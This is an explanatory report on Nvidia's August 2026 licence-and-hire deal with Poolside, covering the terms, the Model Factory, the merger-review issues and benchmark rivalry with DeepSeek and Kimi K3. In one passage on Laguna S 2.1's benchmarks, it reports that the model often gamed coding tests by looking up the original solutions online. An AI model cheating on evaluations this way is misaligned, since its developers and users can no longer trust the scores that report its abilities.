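# Why Nvidia backed Poolside against DeepSeek and Kimi K3 in August 2026

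## What did Nvidia and Poolside agree in August 2026?

In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license software from Poolside, a startup that builds AI models for programming. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 of Poolside's employees and agreed to invest a further $1 billion in the company. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia wanted an American model that anyone could download and run, and that could compete with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K3. Nvidia makes its money from chips and lets people download its own models, so it is not obvious what it stood to gain from the deal.

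### The two companies

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that once mainly drew images for computer games and now do the calculations behind AI. GPUs are by far the largest expense in building AI data centres, according to Fortune (2026). For the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion, of which $89.0 billion came from data centres, and net income of $59.7 billion. Some of its largest customers also design chips that can replace GPUs, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, for their own use or for their clouds. Nvidia has signed deals worth hundreds of billions of dollars with companies across the AI industry. Some investors worry that the money flows back to Nvidia and inflates demand for its products, Fortune reported.

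An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the code that uses them. Training sets the weights. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests, and developers measure and price it in tokens, which are units of text about the length of a short word or part of one. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, though its developer may keep the training data and code private. Customers can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, whether open or closed. The dispute over Chinese models also involves distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and export controls, which are government rules that limit which chips and technologies companies may sell to which countries.

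The Poolside deal added to Nvidia's existing work on open-weight models, which it builds under the name Nemotron. Nvidia's quarterly filing lists $29 billion of commitments to rent cloud computing for research on Nemotron, its other open models and its self-driving software.

Eiso Kant and Jason Warner founded Poolside in 2023. Warner had been chief technology officer of GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. His team there oversaw the creation of the AI coding assistant Copilot, according to *Former GitHub CTO Jason Warner Raises $26 Million* (Newcomer, 2023). Kant had founded several companies that made tools for developers. The two met in 2017 when Warner tried and failed to buy one of those companies for GitHub, according to Contrary Research.

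Their startup sold coding AI to businesses and stood out by running it entirely within the customer's own systems, on its own servers or in a private cloud. Poolside also sent engineers to help the customer's team install it, according to the research firm Sacra. This suits buyers who cannot let their code leave their systems, and Poolside aimed particularly at government and defence software, as 杨 noted in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The company was American by origin but had a Paris subsidiary, and Sifted lists the French billionaire Xavier Niel among its early investors. It built its own family of models, Laguna, using internal software called the Model Factory, and several of the models are open-weight.

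### The terms

Poolside set out the terms in a letter to its investors, which the newsletter Newcomer obtained. The fullest account of them is TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*:

1. Nvidia pays $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the Model Factory. Poolside keeps the software and may license it to others, including Nvidia's competitors.
2. Nvidia offers jobs to 109 Poolside employees. Kant had told a podcast in July that fewer than 115 people worked in engineering and research together, so the offers seem to reach nearly the whole technical staff.
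3. Nvidia invests $1 billion in Poolside at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion, meaning the value of the company before the new cash goes in.
4. The three co-founders, Kant and Warner among them, stay at Poolside.
5. Poolside intends to distribute the fee to its investors by the end of 2027.

The third term implies that Nvidia's new shares come to 1/13 of Poolside, or about 7.7%, because a company worth $12 billion is worth $13 billion after it receives $1 billion. This assumes that nobody else invested at the same time. A second billion from another investor would cut the figure to 1/14, or about 7.1%. Any shares Nvidia already owned would add to its stake.

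In a licence-and-hire deal, a buyer licenses a startup's technology and hires its staff without buying the company. Microsoft gained its top AI executive through a $650 million deal of this kind, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Nvidia, Joining Big Tech Deal Spree, to License Groq Technology, Hire Executives*, which covered Nvidia's similar deal with the chip startup Groq in December 2025. Poolside rejected the comparison in advance, telling its investors that its deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire" (a purchase made for the sake of the staff). It has a point about its founders, because *Nvidia to pay US$6B to Inovia-backed Poolside AI to license tech* (Hemmadi, 2026) notes that founders in other such deals left for the buyer. The point is much weaker for everyone else, because few engineers and researchers would remain if all 109 accepted.

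Forkast's $7 billion figure for the deal combines a $1 billion investment for Poolside to use and a $6 billion fee, most or all of which goes to its shareholders. Hemmadi reports a payout of $76.20 a share and writes that Poolside will distribute "some of" the Nvidia money, while TNW reports that it will distribute the $6 billion. At $76.20 a share, the whole fee would cover about 79 million shares, but neither account gives the number of shares, so we can't check which is right from the payout per share.

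The terms are unusually good for Poolside's investors. According to 杨, the $12 billion valuation excludes the licence fee, so shareholders receive the cash and still own part of a company that Nvidia values at $12 billion. The $6 billion fee is twice Poolside's 2024 valuation of $3 billion, a figure that TipRanks takes from Bloomberg. Nvidia invested in that 2024 round, so if it kept its shares and the payout covers them, it gets back a small part of the fee.

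The $6 billion fee goes to Poolside's investors. Nvidia offered the 109 employees jobs, and they would receive part of the fee only if they own Poolside shares. Some accounts mistakenly have the employees sharing the whole sum, which would be about $55 million each. Poolside dated its failure to raise money to the end of 2025, when it had six weeks to find $2 billion for a large cluster of Nvidia chips and missed the deadline. That was roughly eight months before Nvidia stepped in, not in the final days before, as has also been claimed. The deal was therefore not a last-minute rescue, though Poolside's weak position was surely part of why it sold.

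### Was the $1 billion new?

Nvidia first invested in Poolside in October 2024, when it joined a $500 million funding round (Çıtak, 2025, *Nvidia may pour $1 billion into Poolside as part of $2B mega-round*). Bloomberg reported on 30 October 2025 that Nvidia would invest up to $1 billion in the company, as Reuters relayed in *Nvidia to invest up to $1 billion in AI startup Poolside* (Bajwa, 2025). Nvidia was also backing most of a new group of AI labs at the time, according to Palazzolo in *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI*, and had supplied $800 million of the $2 billion that one of them, Reflection AI, raised that October.

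In 2025, the year before the deal, Poolside was seeking $2 billion at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion, according to The American Bazaar's summary of a Bloomberg report. Nvidia would invest $500 million at first, rising to as much as $1 billion if Poolside met its fundraising targets. Poolside already had more than $1 billion in commitments, including about $700 million from existing investors. These details came from unnamed people describing talks in progress.

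The August 2026 investment has the same maximum size and valuation as a plan from ten months earlier. It could be that earlier commitment being carried out, or new money on top of anything Nvidia had paid in the meantime.

The unchanged price is the best evidence for the first reading. Between the two dates Poolside had lost its cluster, released models and agreed to let a buyer recruit most of its technical staff, so a fresh valuation would be unlikely to come to $12 billion again. Against that reading, half of the 2025 money depended on fundraising targets, and Poolside did not close its $2 billion in time, so Nvidia may never have owed the full amount. 杨, summarising Bloomberg's report of the August deal, also uses a verb that means to invest additionally, but this is weak evidence because it is one word in a second-hand account in another language. TNW writes that Nvidia was "already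 an investor", having committed up to $1 billion the previous October, but does not say whether any of that money had arrived.

As of 26 July 2026, Nvidia reported $25 billion of outstanding commitments to buy equity in AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies. It did not break the total down by company, so its accounts do not show whether Poolside is included.

The $1 billion looks more like the 2025 plan revived at its old price than a new decision, though nobody has shown this. If so, it is weak evidence of how Nvidia's thinking had changed since autumn 2025, and the August 2026 decisions that need explaining are the licence and the job offers.

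### Who reported what

Newcomer reported the story first, on Thursday 20 August, based on the investor letter. Bloomberg and The Information followed, according to Forkast. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software* shows that The Information cited Newcomer's post, so its account of the terms comes from the same letter. Bloomberg's report is stronger corroboration because it had its own sources. 杨 attributes the $6 billion fee and the offers to more than 100 employees to those sources, identified as people familiar with the matter, and describes the $1 billion as a separate arrangement.

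The Wall Street Journal reported on the deal on Saturday 22 August. Its reporters had read the shareholder letter, according to Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy*. The Journal also reported that the deal was meant to produce an open-weight model able to compete with DeepSeek and with Kimi K3, made by the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, according to Tao (2026) in *Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure*, published by the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. Poolside's engineers would work on Nemotron, according to 권 (2026), who cites the Journal in the Korean-language article *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수*.

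The terms of the deal are better sourced than Nvidia's aim. The terms come from Poolside's letter telling its shareholders what they will receive, which the company has strong reasons to get right, and Bloomberg's sources agree on the main figures. Poolside had not published the letter, so outsiders know it through the journalists who obtained it. *NVIDIA invests $6 billion in Poolside to build top-tier open-source AI models* (King of Computer Media, 2026) reports that the Journal attributed the plan to people familiar with the matter, not to the letter. Even a complete copy might not help much with Nvidia's reasons for wanting the software, since the passages reporters have quoted explain only why Poolside gave up building frontier models on its own.

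The Journal's account of the aim is plausible because it fits what Nvidia was already doing with Nemotron, and nobody involved has an obvious reason to invent it. But it is one newspaper's report from unnamed sources whose interests readers don't know, and most of the later coverage that pits Nvidia against DeepSeek and Kimi K3 repeats it without adding a source. It also leaves open why Nvidia would want a rival to the Chinese models, which could be for commercial reasons, political ones or both. Amir Efrati of The Information, whom TNW cites, wrote that it was not clear why Nvidia was paying such a large fee.

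Nvidia had not commented by 21 August, according to TNW, and neither Nvidia nor Poolside immediately replied to PYMNTS. Nvidia did comment on its Groq agreement, when a spokesperson told PYMNTS that it had taken a non-exclusive licence and had not acquired Groq. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued in a public letter on open weights that American leadership in AI would depend on an open ecosystem spreading through the economy. 권 dates that argument to July, before the deal became public, so it is evidence of Huang's general position but does not confirm what the Poolside money was for.

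Nvidia reported its quarterly results on 26 August, its first chance to explain the Poolside deal to shareholders. In the results statement, Nvidia (2026) quoted Huang listing "a thriving open-model ecosystem" among the reasons demand was growing. The account of recent developments in that day's fuller filing does not mention Poolside, but it covers two other arrangements from August: guarantees of up to $105 billion for data centres that OpenAI will lease, and preliminary agreements meant to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital for AI infrastructure. Readers can infer little from the omission, because both arrangements are far larger, and at that quarter's pace Nvidia took in $6 billion of revenue in less than six days.

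In the same pages, Nvidia did tell its shareholders that it believes demand for open models in general "promotes use of our products worldwide". It also warned that demand for its own products could fall if people run those models mainly on competitors' platforms.

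## What did the $6 billion buy, and why was it a licence?

Nvidia paid $6 billion for the right to use Poolside's Model Factory and offered jobs to 109 people who knew how to run it. It didn't need to pay for Poolside's Laguna models, because Poolside had published their weights under permissive licences.

### How the Model Factory works

To build a large model, a lab collects and cleans text, decides how much of each kind to use, trains the model, tests it, and then trains it further on practical tasks. In Latent Space's *Inside the Model Factory*, a July 2026 interview, Kant recalled that three years earlier people did this with loose scripts and improvised data pipelines. He argued that model building is 90% engineering. Poolside therefore set out to shorten the time it took to turn a researcher's idea into a trustworthy result that could go into the next model.

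Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the system. Software extracts the text from raw web pages, keeps the pages in English, removes duplicates and scores the rest for qualities such as educational value. Poolside filtered strictly for its M.1 model and ended up repeating its best documents too often during training. For the next model, XS.2, it discarded only the pages it was confident were noise, about 26% of them, and used the scores to set how often training would draw on the others. It also had AI models rewrite existing documents in new forms, for example by turning mathematics into code. The system can process about 20 trillion tokens a day, equivalent to most of the 27 trillion distinct tokens in Poolside's collection.

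Poolside then has to decide how much code, mathematics and ordinary web text to train the model on. Its AutoMixer program trains about 60 small models, each on a different mixture, and uses the results to predict test scores from the mixture. It then searches for the mixture with the best predicted scores, with a penalty for straying far from a hand-designed one. Poolside tried this on a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Compared with the hand-designed mixture, the new one raised the score on HumanEval+, a coding test, by 43% and the score on MATH, which AutoMixer had not optimised for, by 25%, but it lowered the score on one test of common-sense reasoning by 6.8%.

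Many labs package a whole dataset and copy it to every machine before training starts, so they have to repackage it after each correction. Poolside streams the data instead, so training can begin before the whole dataset is ready, and researchers can change the data mixture by editing a settings file. The training program, Titan, runs identical copies of the model on different groups of GPUs and regularly compares them. If two copies differ, there is a faulty chip or a bug. Poolside caught one machine that was silently making arithmetic errors, and it had already used that machine in earlier runs.

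The Factory tests each model automatically during training. For coding tests, it runs the model's code in containers, which are sealed-off environments that each hold one software project. Poolside maintains containers for roughly a million projects and also uses them for reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes its more successful behaviour more likely. Poolside makes many of its tasks from real changes that programmers made to public code. The model receives the project as it stood before the change and a description of the problem, and its solution must pass the project's own tests. Poolside keeps a task only if the programmer's original fix passes the tests and an empty answer fails them. Starting from about 236,000 changes, this check and some quality filters left between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks.

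A working solution earns 1 point and a failed one earns 0, with small deductions for errors such as a malformed command. The model makes several attempts at each task, and training compares each attempt with the average of the others. If one of four equally long attempts succeeds, it counts as +1, because the other three average 0, and each failure counts as −1/3.

All these parts share one code base and a complete record of every run. A researcher can trace a token in the training data back to its source document, repeat an old experiment exactly, or move a successful change into the next large model by altering one setting. Someone outside the core post-training team was able to run the first post-training stages of XS.2. AI agents use the same system to write code, launch experiments and analyse results, though Kant said people still come up with the ideas.

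Kant said Poolside runs 10,000 to 20,000 experiments a month with fewer than 70 researchers and about 35 engineers. That is roughly 140 to 290 experiments per researcher each month, but most can't be testing separate ideas. One AutoMixer study trains about 60 models. Air Street Press, a venture firm's newsletter that is very favourable to Poolside, reports in *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1* that one researcher used a simple loop to run 500 architecture sweeps over a weekend.

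Release speed is a better measure. Poolside used to take six months per model. It released XS.2 five weeks after training began, and the larger Laguna S 2.1 in under nine weeks. Part of the time saved came from training S 2.1 on the same data as the small model before it, but the Factory is designed to make such reuse easy.

### How good were the models?

Laguna models are mixtures of experts, so each contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for any one token. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, and the number active per token largely determines how much computation it takes to run. M.1 has 226 billion parameters, with 23 billion active, and XS.2 has 33 billion, with 3 billion active. Both came out on 28 April 2026.

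M.1's coding results were respectable but did not stand out. It trailed DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model of similar size, on all four coding tests that Poolside reported. On SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes real software bugs, M.1 solved 74.6% of the problems and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 79.0%.

S 2.1, released on 21 July, was much stronger. The table shows the percentage of tasks that S 2.1 and some competitors solved on three coding tests, as reported in Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026). Nemotron 3 Ultra is Nvidia's own model, and Claude Fable 5 is a closed model from the American company Anthropic.

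| Model | Parameters, total / active (billions) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Multilingual | DeepSWE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laguna S 2.1 | 118 / 8 | 70.2 | 78.5 | 40.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 / 55 | 56.4 | 67.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max | 1,600 / 49 | 64.0 | 76.2 | 9.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 / 50 | 88.3 | – | 69.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | undisclosed | 88.0 | – | 70.0 |

The comparison with Nemotron probably mattered most to Nvidia. Poolside's model was about a fifth the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra and beat it on both tests in the table for which Ultra has a score. It also won on a third test, Toolathlon, by 49.7% to 34.3%. Fewer than 70 people built the model, according to Kant, whom TNW quotes. However, it did not come close to Kimi K3, the best Chinese model.

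Poolside ran its own tests inside its own harness, the program that lets a model use a computer, and took competitors' scores from their developers or from public leaderboards. The scores are therefore not strictly comparable, though Poolside published the full record of every attempt. The tests cover only coding and computer use, and S 2.1 can't process images. The model gets its results partly through long reasoning, using an average of 249,000 tokens per attempt on DeepSWE. At one point during the model's development, Poolside flagged more than half of its attempts on one family of tests for possible cheating, because it had looked up the original solution online. An added instruction generally brought the share below 2%, according to Air Street Press.

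By Poolside's count, its S 2.1 model processed 450 billion tokens in its first week, four times as many as M.1 and XS.2 together processed in their first weeks. Demand exceeded the GPU capacity Poolside had planned for.

### Why Poolside sold

In October 2025 Poolside announced a deal for 40,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips from the cloud company CoreWeave. Kant argued that the bottleneck in AI was finished buildings with power, not chips or energy, according to TBPN Digest's *Poolside's Eiso Kant on securing 40,000 GB300s from CoreWeave* (2025). A year earlier, a company could secure 50 megawatts in six to nine months. By October 2025, 250 megawatts required a 15-year lease worth billions of dollars and a wait of 18 to 24 months. Poolside planned to get around this by building its own data centre in Texas from prefabricated modules.

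The chips were due to come online in January 2026, but Poolside lost them when it missed its deadline to raise the $2 billion. The loss was large for Poolside, which had trained M.1 on 6,144 chips of an older type and later trained S 2.1 on 4,096.

In its letter to investors, Poolside claimed that it could have built a model to rival the frontier with 10,000 to 20,000 of the lost chips, but that the next year's frontier would need a cluster "far more than an order of magnitude" larger. If the $2 billion was the full price of the lost cluster, each chip cost $50,000. At that price, ten times 10,000 chips would cost $5 billion, and ten times the whole lost cluster would cost $20 billion. Nvidia's $1 billion investment would cover a fifth of the first sum and a twentieth of the second. Poolside said it was also short of data-centre space and contracted computing.

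Poolside also gives a less flattering reason in the letter for leaving the business, which is that it expects open models to make human-level AI a commodity and software a low-margin business. Kant had told Latent Space in July that he did not fully know how to build a business on open models. Poolside has little to lose by licensing its tools, because it gives its models away, expects their price to fall and can't afford the next generation.

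Poolside was writing to shareholders about a sale it had already agreed to, so it had reason to make the sale look farsighted. Weeks earlier, Kant was still saying that Poolside could succeed only by making its models as large as its competitors'. A larger Laguna model had just begun a 39-day training run, which would have ended in late August, around the time the deal became public. The shortage of computing power was real, but Poolside seems to have concluded late, possibly when Nvidia made its offer, that it should stop competing at the frontier.

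### What Nvidia already had

Nvidia already had the money and chips to develop open models. It reportedly planned to spend $26 billion on open-weight models, and in March 2026 it had formed the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI companies that would develop open models with it. TNW reported in August that Nvidia was also working towards an open model with a trillion parameters.

Nvidia's researchers were ahead of Poolside's in some areas. Poolside compared XS.2 with Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model of nearly the same size, before either had gone through post-training. Nano was well ahead in mathematics, scoring 82.9% on the MATH test against 58.8%, and also led on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro. XS.2 led on four of the five coding tests, mostly by a few points. Poolside had also borrowed a design feature that Nemotron 3 shares with a DeepSeek model.

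Poolside had a lead in coding, especially in long tasks where a model works alone, and a way of producing new models quickly with few people. Kant and his head of applied research both credited post-training for S 2.1's strength, particularly its tendency to check its work and not stop early. Nvidia could apply the same post-training to a larger model of its own. Poolside's software already ran on Nvidia chips, so Nvidia would not have to rewrite it.

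Nvidia could have learned some of this for free, because Poolside had published so much. In *Poolside's Model Factory*, Brandizzi praised the company for showing its whole assembly line, though he noted that it did not reveal where its training data came from. But the published description would not have given Nvidia a working copy of the system. Kant said that the Factory had grown from a handful of components to thousands, and compared it to Foxconn, which assembles iPhones. He argued that someone who had been at Foxconn from the early days could rebuild it because they had seen every decision behind it, while a visitor to the finished factory could not.

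If he was right, the software would be worth much less to Nvidia without the people, which would explain why the licence came with 109 job offers. Competitors would also gain less from licensing the Model Factory than it seems, because if most of the technical staff leave, they would get thousands of components and few people to explain them.

### Was it worth $6 billion?

If the software is valued at zero, the fee comes to about $55 million per job offer, excluding pay. The amount per hire would be higher if some of the staff declined.

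The models themselves were cheap to train. S 2.1 was released 60 days after training began, and running 4,096 GPUs for all of that time would use about 5.9 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that costs less than $18 million, so $6 billion would pay for more than 300 such runs. This estimate excludes the research leading up to the final run, which Kant stressed costs far more than the run itself. Even so, it seems unlikely that rebuilding the Factory from scratch would cost Nvidia billions.

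Nvidia also had a chance to back the same team for less. Eight months earlier, Poolside had failed to raise $2 billion, a third of the fee. Nvidia was already an investor and could easily have covered the whole amount, but it did not, so something must have raised Poolside's value to Nvidia in the meantime. The most likely reason is the Laguna models. Poolside had released none of them by the end of 2025, but by August 2026 it had one that beat Nvidia's best model at coding. The new Chinese models of those months may also have mattered.

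The strongest argument for the price is that it saved Nvidia time. A company can hire 100 good researchers one by one, but it would need years to form a team with the experience of building a complete system together, and better models come out every few months. Nvidia also has the chips that Poolside lacked, so the same people and software can produce much larger models there. The sum is small for Nvidia, though it equals almost a quarter of the reported $26 billion plan.

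This makes the deal sensible but does not explain why the price was $6 billion rather than $2 billion. Efrati wrote in The Information that the reason for so large a fee was unclear, and that still seems fair. Part of the reason may be that Poolside's investors had to agree. Poolside had been raising money at a valuation of $12 billion, so they had little reason to let the technical staff go for a small fraction of that.

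### Why a licence?

Nvidia had made the same kind of deal twice before, with the networking-chip startup Enfabrica in September 2025 and with Groq that December. According to TNW, all three licences were non-exclusive and their fees totalled about $27 billion.

| Company | Reported | Price | What Nvidia got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enfabrica | September 2025 | about $900 million | licence and staff |
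| Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | licence and most of the staff, including the founders |
| Poolside | August 2026 | $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment | licence and offers to 109 staff |
| Hugging Face | August 2026 | $12.9 billion | the whole company |

Nvidia's investment values what remains of Poolside at $12 billion, twice the licence fee. Poolside still has its founders, software and customers, but it may lose nearly everyone who built its models, and the valuation looks high compared with Groq's. In August 2026, investors including Nvidia valued what remained of Groq at $3.5 billion, about a sixth of what Nvidia had paid for Groq's technology and staff.

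Critics see the licence structure as a way around merger review. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, a company that wants to buy another company's shares or assets worth more than a set threshold (roughly $130 million in 2026) must first notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days. The agencies can extend the wait by demanding more information. An exclusive licence can count as a purchase of assets, because the seller gives up the right to use the assets or license them to anyone else. A non-exclusive licence generally does not count, and neither does hiring people.

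Some lawmakers have complained that deals like the one with Groq effectively bypass merger review, according to 杨, who expects the pressure on Nvidia to grow as it makes more such deals. The companies respond that no acquisition has taken place.

That answer is correct about the licence but less clearly correct about the $1 billion, which buys shares worth far more than the threshold. The law exempts stakes of up to 10% that the buyer holds purely as an investment, and Nvidia's new shares come to about 7.7%. But the FTC has long considered a competitor's stake unlikely to qualify as purely an investment, and Nvidia and Poolside both build AI models. So Nvidia may have had to file for the investment even if it didn't for the rest.

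Regulators can still act against a deal structured as a licence. Under the filing rules, the agencies must disregard any device used to avoid a filing and look at the substance of the deal. They can also challenge a deal that harms competition, whether or not it required a filing. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured its $650 million deal with the startup Inflection to avoid review. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that year that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, then cleared it.

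Regulators would probably have cleared a purchase of Poolside too, since it was a small company in a field with many larger ones. They would most likely have worried about whether Nvidia could extend its power in chips to models. Avoiding a purchase probably helped Nvidia mainly by saving time. Nvidia announced its purchase of the Israeli software company Run:ai in April 2024 but could not complete it until the end of December, after a review by the European Commission. Poolside's team could build almost four models the size of S 2.1 in eight months, and many of its members might have left during a wait that long.

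Nvidia also had no obvious use for some parts of Poolside, such as its government and defence business and the infrastructure company it spun out in January 2026, which was building a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Texas. A licence let Nvidia take the software and the people without the contracts and debts.

Nvidia also buys companies outright. On 26 August, six days after the Poolside deal became public, The Information reported that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, and Nvidia announced the purchase in September. Hugging Face runs the website where developers publish and download open models, including Laguna. A purchase of that size requires a filing, and Nvidia can't complete the deal until the waiting period ends.

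Nvidia accepted a merger review for Hugging Face, at more than twice the price of the Poolside deal, which counts against the idea that it will do anything to escape one. But Nvidia could get most of what it wanted from Poolside by copying the software and hiring the staff. Hugging Face is worth buying because so many developers already use its site, and Nvidia could not have gained those users with a licence and a hundred job offers.

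## How strong was the competition from DeepSeek and Kimi K3?

By August 2026, Kimi K3 performed almost as well as the best closed models, and DeepSeek's newest model scored a few points below K3 at about a quarter of the cost. Nvidia's best model was far behind both, and the gap between it and the strongest Chinese open-weight model had more than tripled since early June.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, opened K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and published the weights by 27 July. Its *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active for each token. Poolside's comparison table listed only 50 billion active parameters for K3, but Poolside published the table in the week after the launch, before Moonshot disclosed the number.

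K3 is a mixture of experts, like Laguna. Each expert layer holds 896 sub-networks and uses 16 of them for each token, plus two more that run for every token. K3 also saves computation on long texts. In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 instead carries forward a running summary of the text. The other 24 layers keep full attention, so they can still look up exact details. A second change lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains. Moonshot says these changes, along with better data and training methods, made training K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor, K2.

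Anyone can download K3, but few can run it, because the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per weight and Moonshot AI recommends spreading it over 64 or more linked chips. Most users therefore pay a company to run it for them. Moonshot set its price at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026). K3's predecessor, K2.6, cost $4 per million output tokens. Moonshot's own licence allows commercial use of the weights with restrictions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* page.

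### DeepSeek's model

DeepSeek previewed its V4 models in April and released the official version of the larger one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, on 13 August, a week before the Poolside deal became public. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and handles only text. Its MIT licence lets people use, change and sell it with almost no conditions.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), focuses on reducing the computation and storage that long inputs require. A model normally stores an entry for every token it has read and uses all the entries to generate the next token. V4-Pro alternates between two types of layer that store fewer entries, which SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro inference benchmarks* page describes in detail. One type merges every four tokens into one entry, which leaves 250,000 entries after a million tokens, and uses only the 1,024 most relevant.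 The other merges every 128 tokens, which leaves about 7,800 entries, and uses all of them. Both also use the most recent tokens without merging them. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the stored entries that DeepSeek's previous model needed.

DeepSeek then trained separate copies of the model as specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, and taught a single model to imitate all of them. Nobody disputes this distillation from DeepSeek's own models.

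In April DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the best closed models by three to six months in reasoning. The August version kept its architecture but was much better at working alone on long tasks. On DeepSWE, the hardest coding test Poolside had used to compare itself with competitors, DeepSeek's own score rose from 12.8% to 62.7%, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*. DeepSeek didn't say what it had changed. Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 had beaten the April preview on that test in July with 40.4%, and it kept that lead over DeepSeek for about three weeks.

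On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its prices and introduced a discount outside peak hours (DeepSeek, 2026). V4-Pro then cost $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens at peak hours, and half as much the rest of the day.

### How close were they to the closed models?

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into a score called the Intelligence Index. Since version 4.1, introduced on 16 June, half the weight has gone to three tests that require a model to use tools over many steps: office tasks, command-line work, and customer service for a bank. The table shows the main models' scores that summer and their average cost per index task. Claude models come from Anthropic and GPT models from OpenAI. Inkling is an open-weight model from the American startup Thinking Machines.

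| Model | Weights | Parameters, total / active (billions) | Index score | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | undisclosed | 63 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | undisclosed | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | undisclosed | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 2,800 / 104 | 57 | $0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | open | 1,600 / 49 | 53 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | closed | undisclosed | 52 | $0.05 |
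| Inkling | open | 975 / 41 | 41 | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | open | 550 / 55 | 38 | – |

The figures for Opus 5, DeepSeek and Luna date from August, after a small rescoring that moved most models by less than a point.

K3 entered the index in third place, one point above Claude Opus 4.8, which had been the best available model a month earlier. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put K3 three points behind the leader. By 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Opus 5 at the top, with K3 about six points behind. Moonshot wrote that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and that the difference was noticeable in use.

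For the office tasks, AI judges compare two models' work on the same task, and the results produce an Elo rating, as in chess. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated K3 at 1668, Fable 5 at 1760 and K2.6 at 1190. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with a lead of *d* points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its comparisons. K3 should therefore win about 37% of the time against Fable 5 and about 94% of the time against its predecessor, K2.6.

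Developers' own scores are a weaker guide because results depend so much on the harness. DeepSeek used its own harness when it reported 87.9% for its August model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the command-line test. Artificial Analysis measured 78.7% with a different harness, and the testing company Vals AI measured 54.7% with a third. Moonshot reported 88.3% for K3, about level with Fable 5's 88.0%, but it also used its own harness. K3's DeepSWE result is more reliable because it comes from the official leaderboard, where K3 scored 67.3%, against 70% for Fable 5 and 73% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

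K3 also had weaknesses that a single score doesn't show. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it averaged 56 minutes per task on a set of long office tasks, about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5. K3 also guessed more than K2.6. On a test of factual knowledge, it answered 46% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 51% of the rest instead of declining to answer, compared with 39% for K2.6. K3's wrong answers therefore covered about 28% of all the questions.

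Price was less of an advantage than much of the news coverage suggested. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* listed "dramatically lower prices" among the reasons for the alarm over K3. K3 cost a third as much per task as Fable 5, but only 10% less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher. DeepSeek was far cheaper than either, but its cost per task had risen about fivefold since the preview, and OpenAI had cut the price of Luna. By late August, a buyer could get almost the same score as DeepSeek's from a closed American model at a fifth of the cost.

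Companies that only wanted cheap answers therefore had less reason to choose a Chinese model than in the spring. But those that wanted to run the model on their own servers, modify it or keep their data private still needed open weights, and the American open-weight models were much worse than the Chinese ones.

### How far behind was Nvidia?

Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra on 4 June. Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) gave it 47.7 points, the highest score of any American open-weight model, against 53.9 for Kimi K2.6. Articles about the Poolside deal often use these scores, which come from the version of the index before 4.1. Artificial Analysis replaced that version a month before K3 came out, so the 9-point difference between K3's 57 and Nemotron's 47.7 isn't a valid comparison.

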